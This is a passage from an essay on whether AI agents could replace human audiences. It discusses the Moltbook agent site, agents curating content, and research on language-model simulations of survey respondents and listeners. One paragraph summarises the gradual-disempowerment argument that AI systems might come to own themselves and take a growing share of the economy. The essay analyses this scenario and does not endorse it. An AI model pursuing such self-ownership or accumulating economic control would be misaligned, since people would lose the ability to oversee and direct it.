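People still supply most of the money in each of these chains. Investors are a partial exception, since they fund services that don't yet cover their costs, but they expect customers to repay them eventually.

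Moltbook seemed to have gone further. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026 as a Reddit-like site where AI agents would post and comment while people watched. Within days it advertised 1.5 million agents. The security company Wiz then gained access to its database and found only about 17,000 human owners behind them, an average of 88 agents each. Wiz also found that people could post while posing as agents, so we can't tell how much of the conversation came from machines.

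Moltbook's agents read and wrote text, but their owners paid to run them, either through a bill from an AI company or through the electricity for a computer at home. People were also an important part of the audience, since they shared screenshots of the strangest posts. In March 2026 the site was bought by Meta, which earns nearly all its revenue from human attention. Moltbook is better evidence that AI agents can fill a platform with posts than that they can sustain one without people.

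The chain could end without a person only if an AI system controlled money and spent it on works for its own purposes. Kulveit and colleagues think some AI systems may effectively come to own themselves. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* sees no competitive reason for this, because an owner can let an AI system invest without supervision and still keep the profits. But the post suggests it could still happen if people came to think it right to let AI systems pursue their own goals and stopped minding that these systems took a growing share of the economy.

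Even then, the systems might not buy songs or stories. If competition kept their income close to the cost of their electricity and computers, they would have nothing left to spend on entertainment. They might still buy text that helped them work, such as market reports. A platform that sold only those would no longer need human audiences, but it would be more like a supplier of business information.

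A less extreme change seems closer, in which people go on paying but agents decide what reaches them. Writers would have to satisfy the agents first, much as they already write headlines for search engines. People could stop using agents that chose badly, but they would find it hard to notice that a novel was missing if no agent had ever shown it to them.

### Simulated listeners

A company that wants to know whether people will like a song currently has to play it to some of them. It could instead give a language model a description of a listener, including what she has played before, and have the model predict how she would react. With a million such descriptions, it could test thousands of versions of a song overnight without playing any of them to customers.

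*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the most encouraging tests. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer a long social survey as that person would. The model's answers matched the person's about 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only 81% of the time, so the model matched those answers about 85% as often as they did.

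A simulation can match most people's responses without being able to tell people apart, which is a harder test. If 70% of listeners like a song, a simulation that predicts everyone will like it is right 70% of the time but can't identify the people who won't.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*, ran that test in 19 studies. They built "digital twins", simulations of particular people, from those people's answers to many earlier questions, then compared the twins with the people on 164 new measures. The average correlation was only about 0.2, so a twin's answers accounted for roughly 4% of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied less than the humans', and the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

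Simulations may do better when a company needs only an overall verdict. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Aslak and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with 57 surveys in which 9,300 people had rated their interest in buying personal care products. Models gave unrealistic results when asked for a number from one to five. The researchers got better results by having the model write a short opinion and then measuring how closely it resembled a typical statement for each rating. This method achieved about 90% of the agreement expected between repeated human surveys. But the people had only reported what they might buy, and toothpaste may be easier to judge from a description than a song is.

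These results are more useful for some of a platform's decisions than for others. A record company choosing a single mostly needs to know the average reaction, while a service recommending songs to a listener needs to know how that listener differs from other people. The tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Companies are already selling the method. Simile, which Park co-founded, raised $100 million in February 2026 to develop simulations of human behaviour.

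Accurate simulations of an audience could serve that audience well. A company could use the simulations to estimate what people would want on reflection, which clicks don't show, and to test whether a design is harmful without exposing anyone to it. It could also use them to find the design that makes it hardest for people to stop watching, and better prediction doesn't determine which of these uses it will choose.

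The simulations also need new information from people, because taste changes. A model trained on data from listeners in 2020 might not reflect that they had tired of a style by 2026. A company could correct the model with a small panel of real listeners, so it would need far fewer judges than customers. Listeners with unusual tastes might have nobody like them on the panel, and the evidence from digital twins suggests that the simulation would be least reliable for some of the people companies already overlook most easily.

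A platform would still need people who pay, because simulated listeners can't. If a change tested well in simulation but real subscribers hated it, some would cancel, and the company would lose as much revenue as it would have without the simulation. It would also discover the mistake later than if it had watched how people reacted, and might never discover it if the change annoyed people without driving them away.
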